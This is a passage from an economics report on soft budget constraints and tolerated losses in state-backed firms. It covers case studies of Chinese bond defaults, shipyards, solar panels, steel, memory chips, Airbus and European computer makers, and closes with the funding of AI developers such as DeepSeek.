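| Any local government stake | 72.4% | 13.3% |

Directors of firms with a minority state stake expected hardly more help than directors of fully private ones. This fits the earlier guess that a small government holding in an American AI developer would raise the expectation of a rescue only slightly. But there were only about 30 such firms, and the Mongolian state had kept its shares from the old system, whereas the US government would be acquiring new ones.

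The state might have kept stakes in the firms most likely to need help, in which case ownership itself would not explain why they expected it. Anderson and colleagues tested for this by using facts about each privatisation that should not affect a firm's prospects of rescue years later, such as the date officials approved the plan. This increased the estimated effect of central ownership. In their final model, a central government stake raises the probability that a director expects any help by 71 percentage points, compared with a gap of about 28 points between the centrally owned and fully private firms in the table. A correction this large depends on the model's statistical assumptions, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Their best guess at why the estimate rose is that the reformers who ran the privatisation kept state shares in firms whose managers were close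 to them, and that these managers lost favour when a more conservative government took over.

Local governments were less generous, probably because they could not borrow and received a fixed transfer from the central government each year. But the local government of Darhan, an industrial city, overspent its 1995 budget by 54 per cent, which suggests that the central government was covering its deficits. Firms that Darhan partly owned expected about as much help as centrally owned ones, so firms seem to expect more help when their funder can itself count on a rescue.

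Firms with a large share of the national market also tended to expect more help, but the number of employees made no clear difference. The sample left out airlines, railways, telecoms and utilities, where governments intervene most. Fewer directors in those industries would probably have said they expected no help.

### Whether soft budgets go with poor performance

Djankov and Murrell combined 31 statistical analyses from 11 studies of transition countries and found that firms with harder budgets did better, usually measured by sales growth or productivity. The result was very unlikely to be due to chance. In one study, soft budgets reduced Bulgarian firms' annual growth by about 3 percentage points. In a Romanian study, the estimated loss was 14 per cent of labour productivity growth a year for a typical difference in the amount of state bank lending.

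After the analyses allowed for other influences, though, the average correlation between the softness of a firm's budget and its performance was only 0.027 in eastern Europe and 0.065 in the former Soviet republics and Mongolia. Budget softness therefore explained less than half of one per cent of the remaining differences in performance. An average effect of three points a year can still explain very little about any one firm, because results varied widely in the 1990s, when some firms doubled their sales and others lost most of theirs.

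A harder problem is that governments rescue firms because those firms are doing badly. If a ministry gives money to a brickworks with a cracked kiln and none to a modern one, a researcher may later find that the aided firm did worse, even if the aid changed nothing. Djankov and Murrell acknowledged that no study had fully solved this problem. When they gave more weight to the analyses that did the most to address it, the evidence for the former Soviet republics and Mongolia weakened from overwhelming to barely significant, while the evidence for eastern Europe remained strong.

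In *Competition and enterprise performance in transition economies*, Carlin, Fries and colleagues (2001) used a survey of 3,300 firms in 25 countries. Their results are among those that Djankov and Murrell combined, and they too found that soft budgets had a broadly negative effect. But among firms that dated from before the reforms, ownership in itself was not significantly related to growth in sales or in sales per employee, although state firms developed fewer new products. Djankov and Murrell, by contrast, found privatisation strongly associated with better performance, except in the former Soviet republics. If Carlin and colleagues are right, an expected rescue does more harm than a state shareholder, and a state firm that expects no rescue may do about as well as a private one. The gap in new products, which Qian and Xu's theory of cautious funders would predict, is a concern for any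 industry that depends on them.

Soft budgets appear to have done some good in American hospitals. Shen and Eggleston, in *The Effect of Soft Budget Constraints on Access and Quality*, found that hospitals with softer budgets were less likely to close "safety net" services, the ones on which poor patients rely. Their heart-attack patients also seemed to survive more often, probably because managers under less pressure to save money make fewer cuts that hurt patients. Eggleston and Shen (2011), in *Soft budget constraints and ownership*, found that for-profit hospitals dropped safety-net services more often and had higher death rates, even with budget softness held constant. Ownership therefore had a separate effect, at least on aspects of quality that no contract can specify. Here too, causation may run backwards, since a government has more reason to rescue a hospital that treats the poor.

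A funder that fills deficits may also take away surpluses. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) studied a change in American hospital finance that rewarded hospitals for treating poor patients. Private hospitals responded strongly, non-profits as much as for-profits. Government hospitals did not, because the local authorities that owned them cut their contributions when the new money arrived. A manager in that position has little reason to avoid losses or earn profits.

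### What lenders expected

Lenders may also expect a government to repay a state firm's debts even though it has never promised to. Investors call this an implicit guarantee, and bond prices help measure it. *The SOE Premium and Government Support in China's Credit Market* (Geng and Pan, 2019) compares Chinese state and private firms with the same credit rating. Private firms had long paid about 0.2 percentage points more interest than state firms. From the second quarter of 2018, when the government tightened credit, the difference rose to well over 1 percentage point. On a bond of 1 billion yuan, the extra interest rose from about 2 million yuan a year to more than 10 million. The difference reflects relative safety, so it could have widened because lenders grew more afraid of private firms, even if they were no more confident of state support.

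On 10 November 2020, Yongcheng Coal and Electricity, a mining company owned by Henan province, failed to repay a bond of 1 billion yuan ($151 million). Caixin's *Default by Henan Coal Mining Company Sends Tremors Across China* (2020) noted that a domestic agency had given the company its highest rating a month before. Fidelity International's *China bond defaults signal a coming of age as state safety net shrinks* described a jump across the domestic market in credit spreads, the extra interest that firms pay over the safest borrowers. Zhou and Di (2020) reported in *East China SOE Bond Default Rocks Markets* that bond funds and bank shares also fell. By the end of the month, state firms in Henan had cancelled four bond issues worth 3.1 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *State Firms Jettison Bond Issuance Plans After Peer’s Shocking Default* (2020).

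The location of that autumn's state-firm defaults surprised investors, according to MacroPolo (2020), a research group on the Chinese economy. They had expected defaults in provinces that were short of money, but Henan's finances were fairly sound. The sums do not explain the alarm, since the three most prominent defaults totalled 6.3 billion yuan (IHS Markit, 2020), while five state firms that filed for bankruptcy in the second half of 2018 had liabilities of 9.9 billion.

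Li and Zhang (2024), in *The Implicit Government Guarantee as a Spillover Channel*, explain how one default could alarm investors across a whole market. Investors could not tell whether Yongcheng was a special case or the authorities had stopped guaranteeing state firms in general, so they marked down all of them. Suppose investors had initially seen a 10 per cent chance that the guarantee was gone, and that a firm like Yongcheng had a 50 per cent chance of defaulting without the guarantee and a 2 per cent chance with it. After the default, they should have put the chance that the guarantee was gone at about 74 per cent. If the firm had belonged to a poor province, where such firms had a 20 per cent chance of defaulting even with the guarantee, the figure would have been only about 22 per cent.

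The guarantee survived, at least in part. Creditors let Yongcheng delay the payment by nine months, and AKE's *China Corporate Defaults* (2020) said that the provincial government had reportedly helped to arrange this. Caixin's *Another SOE Defaults as Hidden Risks Come to Light* (2020) reported that a subsidiary of Jizhong Energy, another state-owned coal group, missed a loan payment later that month but repaid within the grace period, which kept the group's own bonds out of default. Henan afterwards set up a fund to help its firms meet their debts. China's top financial regulator promised "zero tolerance", but only of misconduct. Yongcheng had given away its shares in a regional bank shortly before it defaulted, and lenders suspected it of putting assets out of their reach.

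### Firms that states let fail

China closed a great many state firms in the late 1990s, under a policy of "grasping the large and letting go of the small". The number of state-controlled industrial firms fell from about 65,000 in 1998 to about 21,000 in 2007, through privatisations and mergers as well as closures. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song found in 2015 that the firms that closed had been smaller and less productive than the survivors. In Hungary, Kornai and Matits had found that the firms about to disappear were often more profitable than the rest. Under the process Chinese officials set up, performance had at least some influence on which firms closed.

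Workers bore much of the loss. State firms laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003, many of whom received a small allowance for up to three years. The state banks bore the rest until 1999 and 2000, when four new state companies took over about 1.4 trillion yuan of their bad loans at face value. The government therefore hardened the budgets of its small factories but rescued the banks that had lent to them. Production mostly continued under other owners. In 1998, for example, the government set out to scrap 10 million cotton spindles and dismiss 1.2 million textile workers, but ten years later China was exporting far more textiles.

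Large firms in favoured industries have fared differently, as two Chinese chip companies show. Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate 51 per cent owned by Tsinghua University, had borrowed heavily to buy and build chip businesses. It owed around 200 billion yuan when it defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond, days after Yongcheng's default. A Beijing court began to reorganise it in 2021, and a consortium that included state-owned investors took it over the next year for 60 billion yuan. The university and the private co-owner lost their shares, and creditors had to wait and to accept part of what they were owed in new debt or shares. But Unigroup's chip-design companies stayed in business, and Yangtze Memory, the memory-chip maker it had helped to found, kept expanding with other state money.

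Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. In Schaffer's model, a manager whose firm is rescued still collects the usual bonus. In Unigroup's case, the state preserved the business but punished the manager. This would give later managers a strong reason to be careful if they believed Zhao was punished for the firm's losses rather than for corruption.

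Wuhan Hongxin closed without ever selling a chip. Its founders announced in 2017 that they would build an advanced chip factory for about 128 billion yuan, with the support of a district government in Wuhan. The project had used about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019, and in mid-2020 the district admitted that the project was running out of money. The district took over the company that November and dismissed the staff a few months later. Chinese media reported that the private founders had put in none of the capital they had promised, so the district, the contractors and the lenders bore most of the loss.

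Dewatripont and Maskin's refinancing condition, which leaves out money already spent, helps explain the difference. Hongxin still needed more than 110 billion yuan and had no working technology, so even a funder inclined to rescue it had reason to stop. Unigroup's businesses were already making chips, and keeping them open cost little compared with their value to Beijing. Hongxin's backer was also a single city district, which could not have paid for the rest. Wuhan lost little of its chip industry by letting Hongxin fail, since Yangtze Memory is in the same city.

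### Loss-making firms since 2020

Governments elsewhere have been just as selective. In South Africa, the regional airline SA Express entered liquidation in April 2020 after the state declined to provide more money. That October, the government allocated 10.5 billion rand to the larger South African Airways. In 2023 it agreed to take on or service 254 billion rand of debt owed by Eskom, which no government could close because it generates most of the country's electricity. Eskom resembles the monopolist in Segal's model, which could stay weak because the state needed its output.

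Italy closed Alitalia in October 2021. It had lent the airline €1.3 billion over four years, and the European Commission later judged the loans to be illegal aid. ITA Airways, a new state-owned company, began flying the next day with €1.35 billion of public capital and about 2,800 employees, compared with more than 10,000 at Alitalia. Alitalia's staff and creditors therefore faced a hard budget constraint, even though the Italian state continued to fund an airline.

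Economists call a firm a zombie if it cannot cover the interest on its debts for years but stays open. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that the share of zombies among listed companies in 14 rich countries had risen from about 4 per cent in the late 1980s to 15 per cent in 2017. Most of these companies had private owners, so state ownership cannot account for much of the rise. Zombies that recovered were likely to relapse. The measure cannot distinguish a failing firm whose bank will not admit a loss from a young firm whose investors are waiting for a product, although Banerjee and Hofmann tried to exclude such young firms by counting only companies with low share prices. OpenAI, for example, would not count as a zombie under that test despite its losses.

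In 2020 the International Monetary Fund compared about a million firms in 109 countries and found that state-owned firms were on average about a third less productive than private ones. The gap among state firms themselves was larger, with those in countries with little corruption more than three times as productive as those in countries where it was severe.

### Whether the state causes the losses it owns

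A state often owns a business because nobody else will. Suppose a country has 100 bus routes, 20 of which would lose money under any operator. If private companies take the 80 profitable routes and the state runs the rest, every state route loses money and every private one makes a profit, even though ownership has no effect on either. Privatisation can give the same false impression that ownership affects profit if governments sell their best firms first.

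Few studies have ruled this out. Djankov and Murrell found that only 53 per cent of the estimates comparing state and private ownership used methods that might correct for it. Researchers who corrected for it got different results in different countries. In Mongolia, the effect of state ownership on expected rescue grew after the correction, whereas in an earlier Russian study, as Anderson and colleagues note, the effect of ownership on government assistance became considerably weaker.

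*Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity* (Hu, Lin and Yan, 2021) traces the soft budgets of Chinese state firms to "policy burdens", which are tasks the government imposes, such as keeping surplus workers. Suppose this duty costs a steelworks $40 million a year, but its managers report a loss of $70 million and blame all of it on the duty. The ministry cannot tell how much of the loss the duty caused. Paying less than $70 million could bankrupt the firm for following orders, so the ministry covers the full loss, and the managers learn that they can blame their own mistakes on the government's instructions.

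In *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, Li (2008) set out to test the two explanations on a survey of Chinese enterprises. If ownership is the cause, selling the steelworks should harden its budget, but if the burden is the cause, a private owner who had to keep the surplus workers would still be rescued. The Mongolian survey offers slight evidence against the burden theory, since firms that had provided more housing, clinics and child care under socialism did not expect more help. But Anderson and colleagues doubted that this applied to China, where older state firms also had to pay their own pensioners.

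An AI developer employs few people for its size, so a duty to preserve jobs would hardly matter to it. A government might instead require the developer to train its models on domestic chips that are slower than foreign ones. If the next model performed poorly, the government, like the owner of the steelworks, could not tell how much of the failure came from the chips and how much from the developer.

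## Whether tolerated losses have won markets

Around 2000, Chinese shipyards built less than a tenth of the world's ships. By 2009 they were building more than the yards of any other country. The Chinese state had paid heavily for this growth, and the yards kept expanding after ship prices collapsed in 2008. A firm wins a war of attrition only when a rival gives up, so this growth alone does not show that China won by bearing losses longest, although it looks that way. Winning a market can also cost more than the market is worth.

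### Chinese shipyards

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, studied the shipbuilding industry from 1998 to 2014 and sorted the state's support into three types. Production subsidies, such as cheap steel and loans to buyers, made ships cheaper to build or easier to sell. Investment subsidies, such as low-interest long-term loans, helped yards expand. Entry subsidies, such as cheap coastal land and quick licences, helped new yards open. Nobody had published the totals, partly because trade agreements forbid many such subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from how the yards behaved.

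Barwick and colleagues estimated that production subsidies to shipyards from 2006 to 2008 equalled between 14 and 18 per cent of the average price per ton. Their reasoning starts from the assumption that a yard takes on work until one more ton would cost about as much to build as it sells for. Suppose ships sell for 15,000 yuan a ton, but in 2006 a yard takes so many orders that, judging by its past behaviour, the last ton should cost 17,100 yuan. Unless the yard is knowingly losing money on that ton, somebody must be covering the other 2,100 yuan, which is roughly the subsidy they estimated. (Their tons measure shipyard work, so a complicated ship counts for more.) By similar reasoning, they estimated that the state covered 27 per cent of the basic cost of new investment at first and 46 per cent from 2009. In the main shipbuilding provinces, it also covered more than half the cost of opening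 a yard.

With this method, anything else that lowered Chinese costs in 2006 would look like a subsidy. Barwick and colleagues checked for this by comparing Chinese yards with Japanese and Korean ones over the same years, and got a slightly larger figure. A soft budget constraint is harder to rule out, because a manager who expected a rescue might also take orders at a loss, and the calculation would count that as a production subsidy.

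The estimated support came to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, when the industry's total revenue was about 1,360 billion yuan. Chinese shipyards had 42 per cent of the world market with the support and would have had about 29 per cent without it. South Korea's share fell from 48 to 39 per cent and Japan's from 23 to 20. But few rival yards closed, and the Japanese and Korean ones that did had accounted for only 1.6 per cent of world production.

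Chinese yards gained 153 billion yuan in gross profit, while shipowners gained 290 billion from lower prices. Chinese owners placed less than a tenth of the world's orders, so much of the money ended up abroad. Barwick and colleagues then simulated the industry to 2050 to estimate how much profit each type of support would eventually produce.

| Support in place | Extra profit for Chinese yards per 100 yuan of support |
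|---|---|
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| All three together | 18 |

No type of subsidy raised profits by as much as it cost. Investment subsidies did best because they added lasting capacity and went mostly to efficient yards. Entry subsidies, which made up more than two-thirds of the total, attracted small yards with high costs, and production and investment subsidies then kept those yards open. Officials with output targets may still have been satisfied, since every 100 yuan of production or investment subsidy raised the industry's revenue by about 150 yuan.

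In the simulations, returns also depended on when the state spent the money. A fixed budget for production and investment returned 38 per cent if spent in the boom of 2006 to 2008, but 70 per cent if spent in the slump that followed. Spending returns less in a boom because expansion is expensive and weak firms join in, whereas in a slump good yards stand idle. China spent 90 per cent of the money during the boom. A state might therefore get more for its money by waiting until private investors pull back than by joining them at the peak.

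Temporary support also returned more than permanent support, at 55 per cent against 47 per cent in a market without booms and slumps, and it returned 75 per cent when it went to the most productive yards. Kornai likewise advised that help should have a fixed end. But choosing the right yards was difficult. Of the 56 yards on the government's "White List" of favoured yards that Barwick and colleagues could match to their data, only 31 were among the 56 most profitable in their model. The list leaned towards state-owned yards, although ownership made no significant difference to a yard's production costs.

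Most of this was planned subsidy, which went to private yards and joint ventures as well as state yards. It did not guarantee survival, and the number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. The yards' costs tended to rise with past output rather than fall with experience. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) summarises an earlier study by Kalouptsidi, which found that subsidies had moved production from low-cost Japanese yards to higher-cost Chinese ones.

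China may have subsidised its shipyards to expand trade and naval production rather than to earn profits. Barwick and colleagues calculated that the larger world fleet cut freight rates for bulk carriers by about 6 per cent and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, compared with average subsidies of $11.3 billion. The extra trade is not all gain, because producing the goods uses resources, but even a small net benefit on that volume would change the verdict on the subsidies. Thirteen state-owned yards built both warships and merchant ships, and their output of each grew several-fold.

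European governments had tried to save their shipyards a generation earlier. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, describe the record of national shipbuilding programmes as mixed. Sweden had been one of the world's largest builders until the 1973 oil crisis destroyed demand for tankers. Its government took over most of the big yards in 1977, covered their losses for about a decade, and then closed the last of those that built large merchant ships. Britain nationalised its yards in the same year, with much the same result. These rescues were intended mainly to save jobs, and they failed because Asian yards could build the same ships for less and had no need to leave the market.

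### Solar panels

In solar panels, the rivals of state-backed firms left the market. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of subsidies to large manufacturers in 15 industries. Solar panels were the most heavily subsidised industry between 2005 and 2024, with subsidies of nearly 3.2 per cent of revenue, against an average of 0.9 per cent. Producers based in OECD countries had 80 per cent of the world market in 2005 and less than 10 per cent in 2023. Many closed, shrank or sold themselves to competitors. Q-Cells of Germany, one of the largest makers of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012.

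Most of the Chinese winners were private firms with local-government support. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* recounts that they first grew as exporters with help from provinces and cities. When European governments cut their payments for installing panels after the financial crisis, Beijing created a domestic market to save the industry, but it did not rescue every firm. Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, defaulted in 2013 and lost its Chinese factories to another private company.

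China's solar subsidies seem to have paid for themselves, at least until 2020. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of city solar policies between 2004 and 2020 from differences in when cities adopted them. Subsidies for production and innovation did more than subsidies for buying panels. After allowing for the business that subsidised cities took from others, they calculated that the benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost by 65 per cent, or by twice that if they counted environmental benefits. Innovation subsidies gave the best value. In a summary of the work, they credit innovation and learning by doing, in which firms learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Barwick and colleagues had looked for such learning in the shipyards and found none.

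But the Chinese firms did not earn monopoly profits after winning the market. Many of them, each with new factories, remained after the foreign firms left. By 2024, according to the OECD, average prices were below the break-even point of several Chinese producers, and the industry was making large losses and cutting jobs. Tax concessions and cheap loans shrank that year, while government grants stayed high.

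### Cheap loans and the steel industry

Cheap loans are a large part of Chinese support. The OECD measures the subsidy by comparing the interest a firm pays with what a lender would normally charge a firm in its financial condition (*The market implications of industrial subsidies*, 2025). If a steelmaker owes $10 billion at 3 per cent when its finances would justify 6, the subsidy is $300 million a year. The estimate depends on the benchmark rate, and a benchmark of 5 per cent would reduce it to $200 million. The OECD's database omits shares that governments buy on generous terms, so it probably understates support for firms that rely on state investment funds.

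A below-market loan may be a planned subsidy or a rescue. The OECD found that such lending rises in crises and when firms are in distress, as when the US government lent to carmakers in 2009 and China supported heavy industry in 2015 and 2016. Firms in which governments own more than a quarter of the shares receive more of it than private firms do. Its effect on productivity and profit is less harmful in China than elsewhere. The OECD suggests this is because China routinely lends below market rates to many firms, while other governments do so mostly for firms in trouble, which would perform badly anyway.

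Across the OECD's database, subsidies raised market share without raising productivity or profitability. The OECD estimates that they explain about 59 per cent of the market share that Chinese firms gained between 2005 and 2023, compared with 22 per cent for growing firms from all countries combined. In Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Chinese researchers reject this account of China's emerging industries. They object that the database covers only 147 Chinese firms and report that the OECD itself estimates those firms' subsidies at 2.4 per cent of revenue. A subsidy of that size would matter little to a software company, but it may match or exceed a steelmaker's profit in an ordinary year.

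Steel fits the OECD's account better than solar does. The OECD's *Steel Outlook* (2026) reports that the median Chinese steel firm received about 15 times as much subsidy in 2024, relative to its assets, as the median firm elsewhere. Worldwide, heavily subsidised steelmakers gained market share even when they were less profitable, less efficient and deeper in debt than their competitors. The OECD's *Subsidies and market share in the global steel industry* adds that support for one firm discourages investment by others. Governments own much of the industry, and state manufacturers in general tend to perform poorly despite the extra support, according to the OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024).

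Chinese steelmakers exported a record 131 million tonnes in 2025, more than the European Union produced, according to the OECD's *Steel excess capacity continues to weigh on global markets* (2026). Yet they have not driven out foreign rivals as the solar firms did, partly because other governments have stepped in to keep their own steel industries running. In April 2025 the British government took control of the Scunthorpe steelworks to stop its Chinese owner from closing the blast furnaces. In June the United States doubled its tariff on most imported steel to 50 per cent.

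### Beijing loses patience with price wars

Chinese officials use the word "involution" for competition that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. In July 2025 the country's leaders promised to curb it, and a national plan for steel that year discouraged sales below cost. Polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, became a test of whether they could curb such competition. An executive interviewed in 蔡 (2026), *八大硅料龙头倡议所有产品售价不得低于成本*, estimated that by August 2026 polysilicon sold for about 30,000 yuan a tonne and cost more than 40,000 to make. Nearly half the demand for solar products came from abroad, so the executive thought Chinese companies were paying to supply foreign users. The shipyards had likewise paid to supply foreign shipowners.

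Eight large producers pledged that month to stop selling below cost, even in tenders (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). The executives who spoke to 蔡 doubted that a pledge would work without enforcement, because some firms had ignored earlier agreements. They also pointed out that "cost" might mean cash expenses, production costs or the full cost including debt and depreciation. A firm desperate for cash would prefer to count only cash expenses.

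The government tried to settle the matter in September with new national rules. These base the calculation on each firm's own cost of making a product or, if that cannot be established, on the industry average less a margin, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). An official quoted in the article warned that below-cost selling could allow "bad money to drive out good". China Economic Review's *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war* (2026) also mentions tighter limits on energy use, which should push out inefficient producers. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes a shift in priorities from adding capacity to market discipline. Later that month, a senior regulator promised cost investigations and price inspections, according to Global Times' *China's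 top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

So a state can stop tolerating losses even in an industry where its firms have beaten foreign rivals. But a minimum price is a strange way to harden a budget, because it indirectly rescues firms by making customers pay. The executives replied that high-cost factories would lose their orders once nobody could sell below cost, which is plausible if efficient factories have enough spare capacity to serve everyone.

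Some local governments still support their steelmakers. The OECD counted 59 local programmes to support steel in 2025. Yunhe county, in Zhejiang province, offered steelmakers a grant of up to 2.3 per cent of annual sales and a bonus for each tonne above an agreed level. Under a scheme in Hebei, banks had lent 15.8 billion yuan at reduced rates for cleaner equipment by early 2025. Nearly all of it went to 11 steel companies, which were not required to close any capacity. The central government wants less steel produced, but a county whose steelworks closes loses jobs and tax revenue, while most of the benefit of the resulting higher prices goes to steelworks elsewhere.

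### Memory chips

Rescues of memory-chip makers have both succeeded and failed. When prices collapsed in 2001, Hynix, a private South Korean company, could not pay its debts. In an unplanned rescue, its creditors, several of them state-owned banks, extended some of its loans and exchanged others for shares. The American government concluded that the South Korean government had directed the rescue, and in 2003 it imposed a duty of 44 per cent on Hynix's chips. Hynix survived and was making large profits by 2004. The South Korean group SK took control in 2012, and the company, now SK Hynix, later led the market for the fast memory used with AI chips.

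In 2009, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan put 30 billion yen into Elpida, Japan's last large maker of the same kind of memory, as part of a larger aid package. Elpida still went bankrupt in February 2012, owing about 448 billion yen, and was bought by Micron, an American company with private shareholders. Qimonda, a German competitor, had already failed in 2009 after talks on a rescue involving the state of Saxony broke down.

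By the mid-2010s Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron accounted for more than 90 per cent of world sales of the main type of memory chip, and they could earn high profits in good years. One of the three was state-backed, but Elpida, another state-backed firm, lost out to a private rival. Elpida had good technology, but a strong yen made its exports expensive and its funder was willing to pay once but not repeatedly. China has chosen steadier support. The OECD puts subsidies to Chinese semiconductor firms at nearly 10 per cent of revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a long-run average of just over 2 per cent for the industry worldwide.

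### Airbus and its loans

Airbus began in 1970 as a French and German consortium of state-owned and private aircraft makers. Britain and Spain joined later. The governments paid for much of each new model's development through launch aid, a loan that the company repays as it sells the aircraft. Suppose a government lends €1 billion for a model that it expects to sell 400 times, and asks for €2.5 million from each sale before interest. If Airbus sells only 200, the government gets back €500 million. It loses the other €500 million, a risk it accepted when it set the loan's amount and terms, before anyone knew how the aircraft would sell.

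That makes launch aid closer to patient capital than to a rescue. Airbus needed the patience, because it went well over a year in the mid-1970s with almost no orders for its first model, the A300. In 1977 it lent four A300s to Eastern Air Lines of the United States for six months, practically free, and Eastern then bought 23. The later A320 sold in the thousands, and the British government got back more than it had lent for that model. Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025.

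Two American rivals also left the airliner market. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the early 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Airbus was only partly responsible, because Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had damaged each other by building very similar aircraft at the same time. Lockheed had government help too, a federal guarantee for $250 million of loans in 1971.

The terms of launch aid did not always protect taxpayers. Airbus ended production of the A380 after delivering 251, far fewer than it had hoped, and part of the launch aid was still unpaid. The World Trade Organization ruled that governments had charged less interest than private lenders would have, and in 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The early consortium did not publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much its success cost.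 But governments negotiated aid separately for each model, and a 1992 agreement with Washington capped their direct support at a third of development costs, so Airbus's managers had to raise the rest from people who expected to be repaid.

### Computer makers that never caught up

The same governments had less success with computers. France launched its Plan Calcul in 1966, after the US government blocked the sale of a powerful American computer to the French nuclear programme. The state initially gave planned subsidies and orders to CII, a new company with private shareholders. CII could not keep up with IBM, and the government arranged a merger with another struggling firm in the mid-1970s, then nationalised the merged company in 1982 and renamed it Bull. Between 1990 and 1993, Bull lost about 20 billion francs. In 1994 the European Commission approved 11.1 billion francs of new state capital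 on condition that France privatise the company.

Britain formed ICL in 1968 by merging its main computer makers, with a government grant and a small state shareholding. In 1981 the government had to guarantee £200 million of its loans. ICL recovered partly by using chips from Fujitsu of Japan, which bought 80 per cent of the company in 1990.

IBM spent about $5 billion in the 1960s on a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Customers who had written programs for those computers did not want to rewrite them for one from Bull in France or ICL in Britain, even at a discount. Microprocessors then made small computers cheap, and much of the demand for large ones shifted to them. Bull's and ICL's funders had been patient, but the experience they had paid for was with large computers, which were becoming less important.

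### When tolerating losses paid, and how AI compares

Tolerated losses did the most to win markets where the product changed little, where costs fell as firms produced more, where production needed expensive plant, and where technology moved slowly enough for a follower to catch up.

| Industry | Stable product | Learning by producing | Large fixed plant | Slow-moving frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
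| Chinese ships | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Large share, poor return |
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Most foreign rivals gone, then heavy losses |
| Steel | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Larger share, rivals protected |
| Memory chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but predictable | One rescued firm won, another failed |
| Airbus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About half the market |
| European computers | No | Some | Less | No | Failure |

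The table is based on judgement, and six industries are too few to separate the effects of the different conditions. Governments also chose these industries, often because they already seemed promising or important.

A stable product matters because a firm that sells at a loss today hopes to sell much the same thing at a profit later. A dry dock from 2008 can still be used to build ships that people want, but an AI model loses most of its value once better ones appear, often within a year or two. A developer that outlasts its rivals must therefore pay for another model before it can profit from their exit. The OECD expects subsidies to drive rivals out most readily where goods are alike and large-scale production is much cheaper. Access to an established model is becoming such a good, since many customers can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. But customers who can switch that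 easily will also leave when the surviving firm raises its prices.

Firms learn as they produce, so early losses can lead to lower costs later. The American engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that each time a factory's total output of aircraft doubled, the labour cost per aircraft fell by about 20 per cent. A maker that has built eight times as many aircraft as its rival, which is three more doublings, therefore needs only about half as much labour for each one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). AI developers learn from every training run and from how customers use their models, but much of what they learn reaches competitors through published research, staff who change jobs, and distillation. A state that paid for its developers to learn would therefore also pay for some of what their rivals learn.

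Frontier AI needs large fixed plant, but a data centre does not leave the market when its owner fails. Another developer can buy or rent it, perhaps cheaply enough to become a more dangerous competitor than the company that built it. The chips inside also become outdated within several years, much sooner than a blast furnace or a dry dock, so a state that wanted to keep competing would have to pay to replace them repeatedly.

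AI differs from ships and steel most in how fast its technology advances, but memory chips show that a patient funder can succeed even in a fast-moving industry. Memory makers knew roughly what the next generation of chips would look like and which machines they would need to make it, whereas the makers of large computers did not foresee that their customers would want small ones. Qian and Xu's theory implies that a state-backed developer is safest while progress comes from larger versions of known methods. If new methods take over, it risks repeating Bull's mistake of perfecting a machine that fewer and fewer people need. Its chances look better in supplying established models cheaply, though the solar firms did this with panels and ended up asking the government to stop them from undercutting one another.

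## How state-backed AI developers are funded and what limits them

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, took no outside money until June 2026. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also founded (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). For three years, Liang himself decided whether to cover DeepSeek's losses.

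DeepSeek's losses were small. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* reports a net loss of 935 million yuan for 2025 and about 715 million yuan ($107 million) for January to July 2026. By comparison, OpenAI lost an average of more than $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

### DeepSeek's two rounds

According to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, a state chip fund did not lead DeepSeek's June funding round, although early reports had suggested one would. Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Tencent, an internet company, reportedly supplied another 10 billion, and CATL, a battery maker, 5 billion. The central government's National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed about 1 billion, or 2 per cent.

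According to TrendForce, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, could not sell for five years, and got no votes in DeepSeek. The only exception was the national AI fund, which bought DeepSeek shares directly, with votes and no lock-up. The state therefore got better terms than the private investors, which is the reverse of a subsidy. Its votes give it little influence, since 1 billion yuan bought less than 0.3 per cent of the company.

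DeepSeek never announced this round, and the voting terms come from unnamed sources. Company filings give firmer support for the price. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that a luggage maker told the stock exchange that a fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies a value of 351 billion yuan. A medical company's filing implies about 357 billion yuan.

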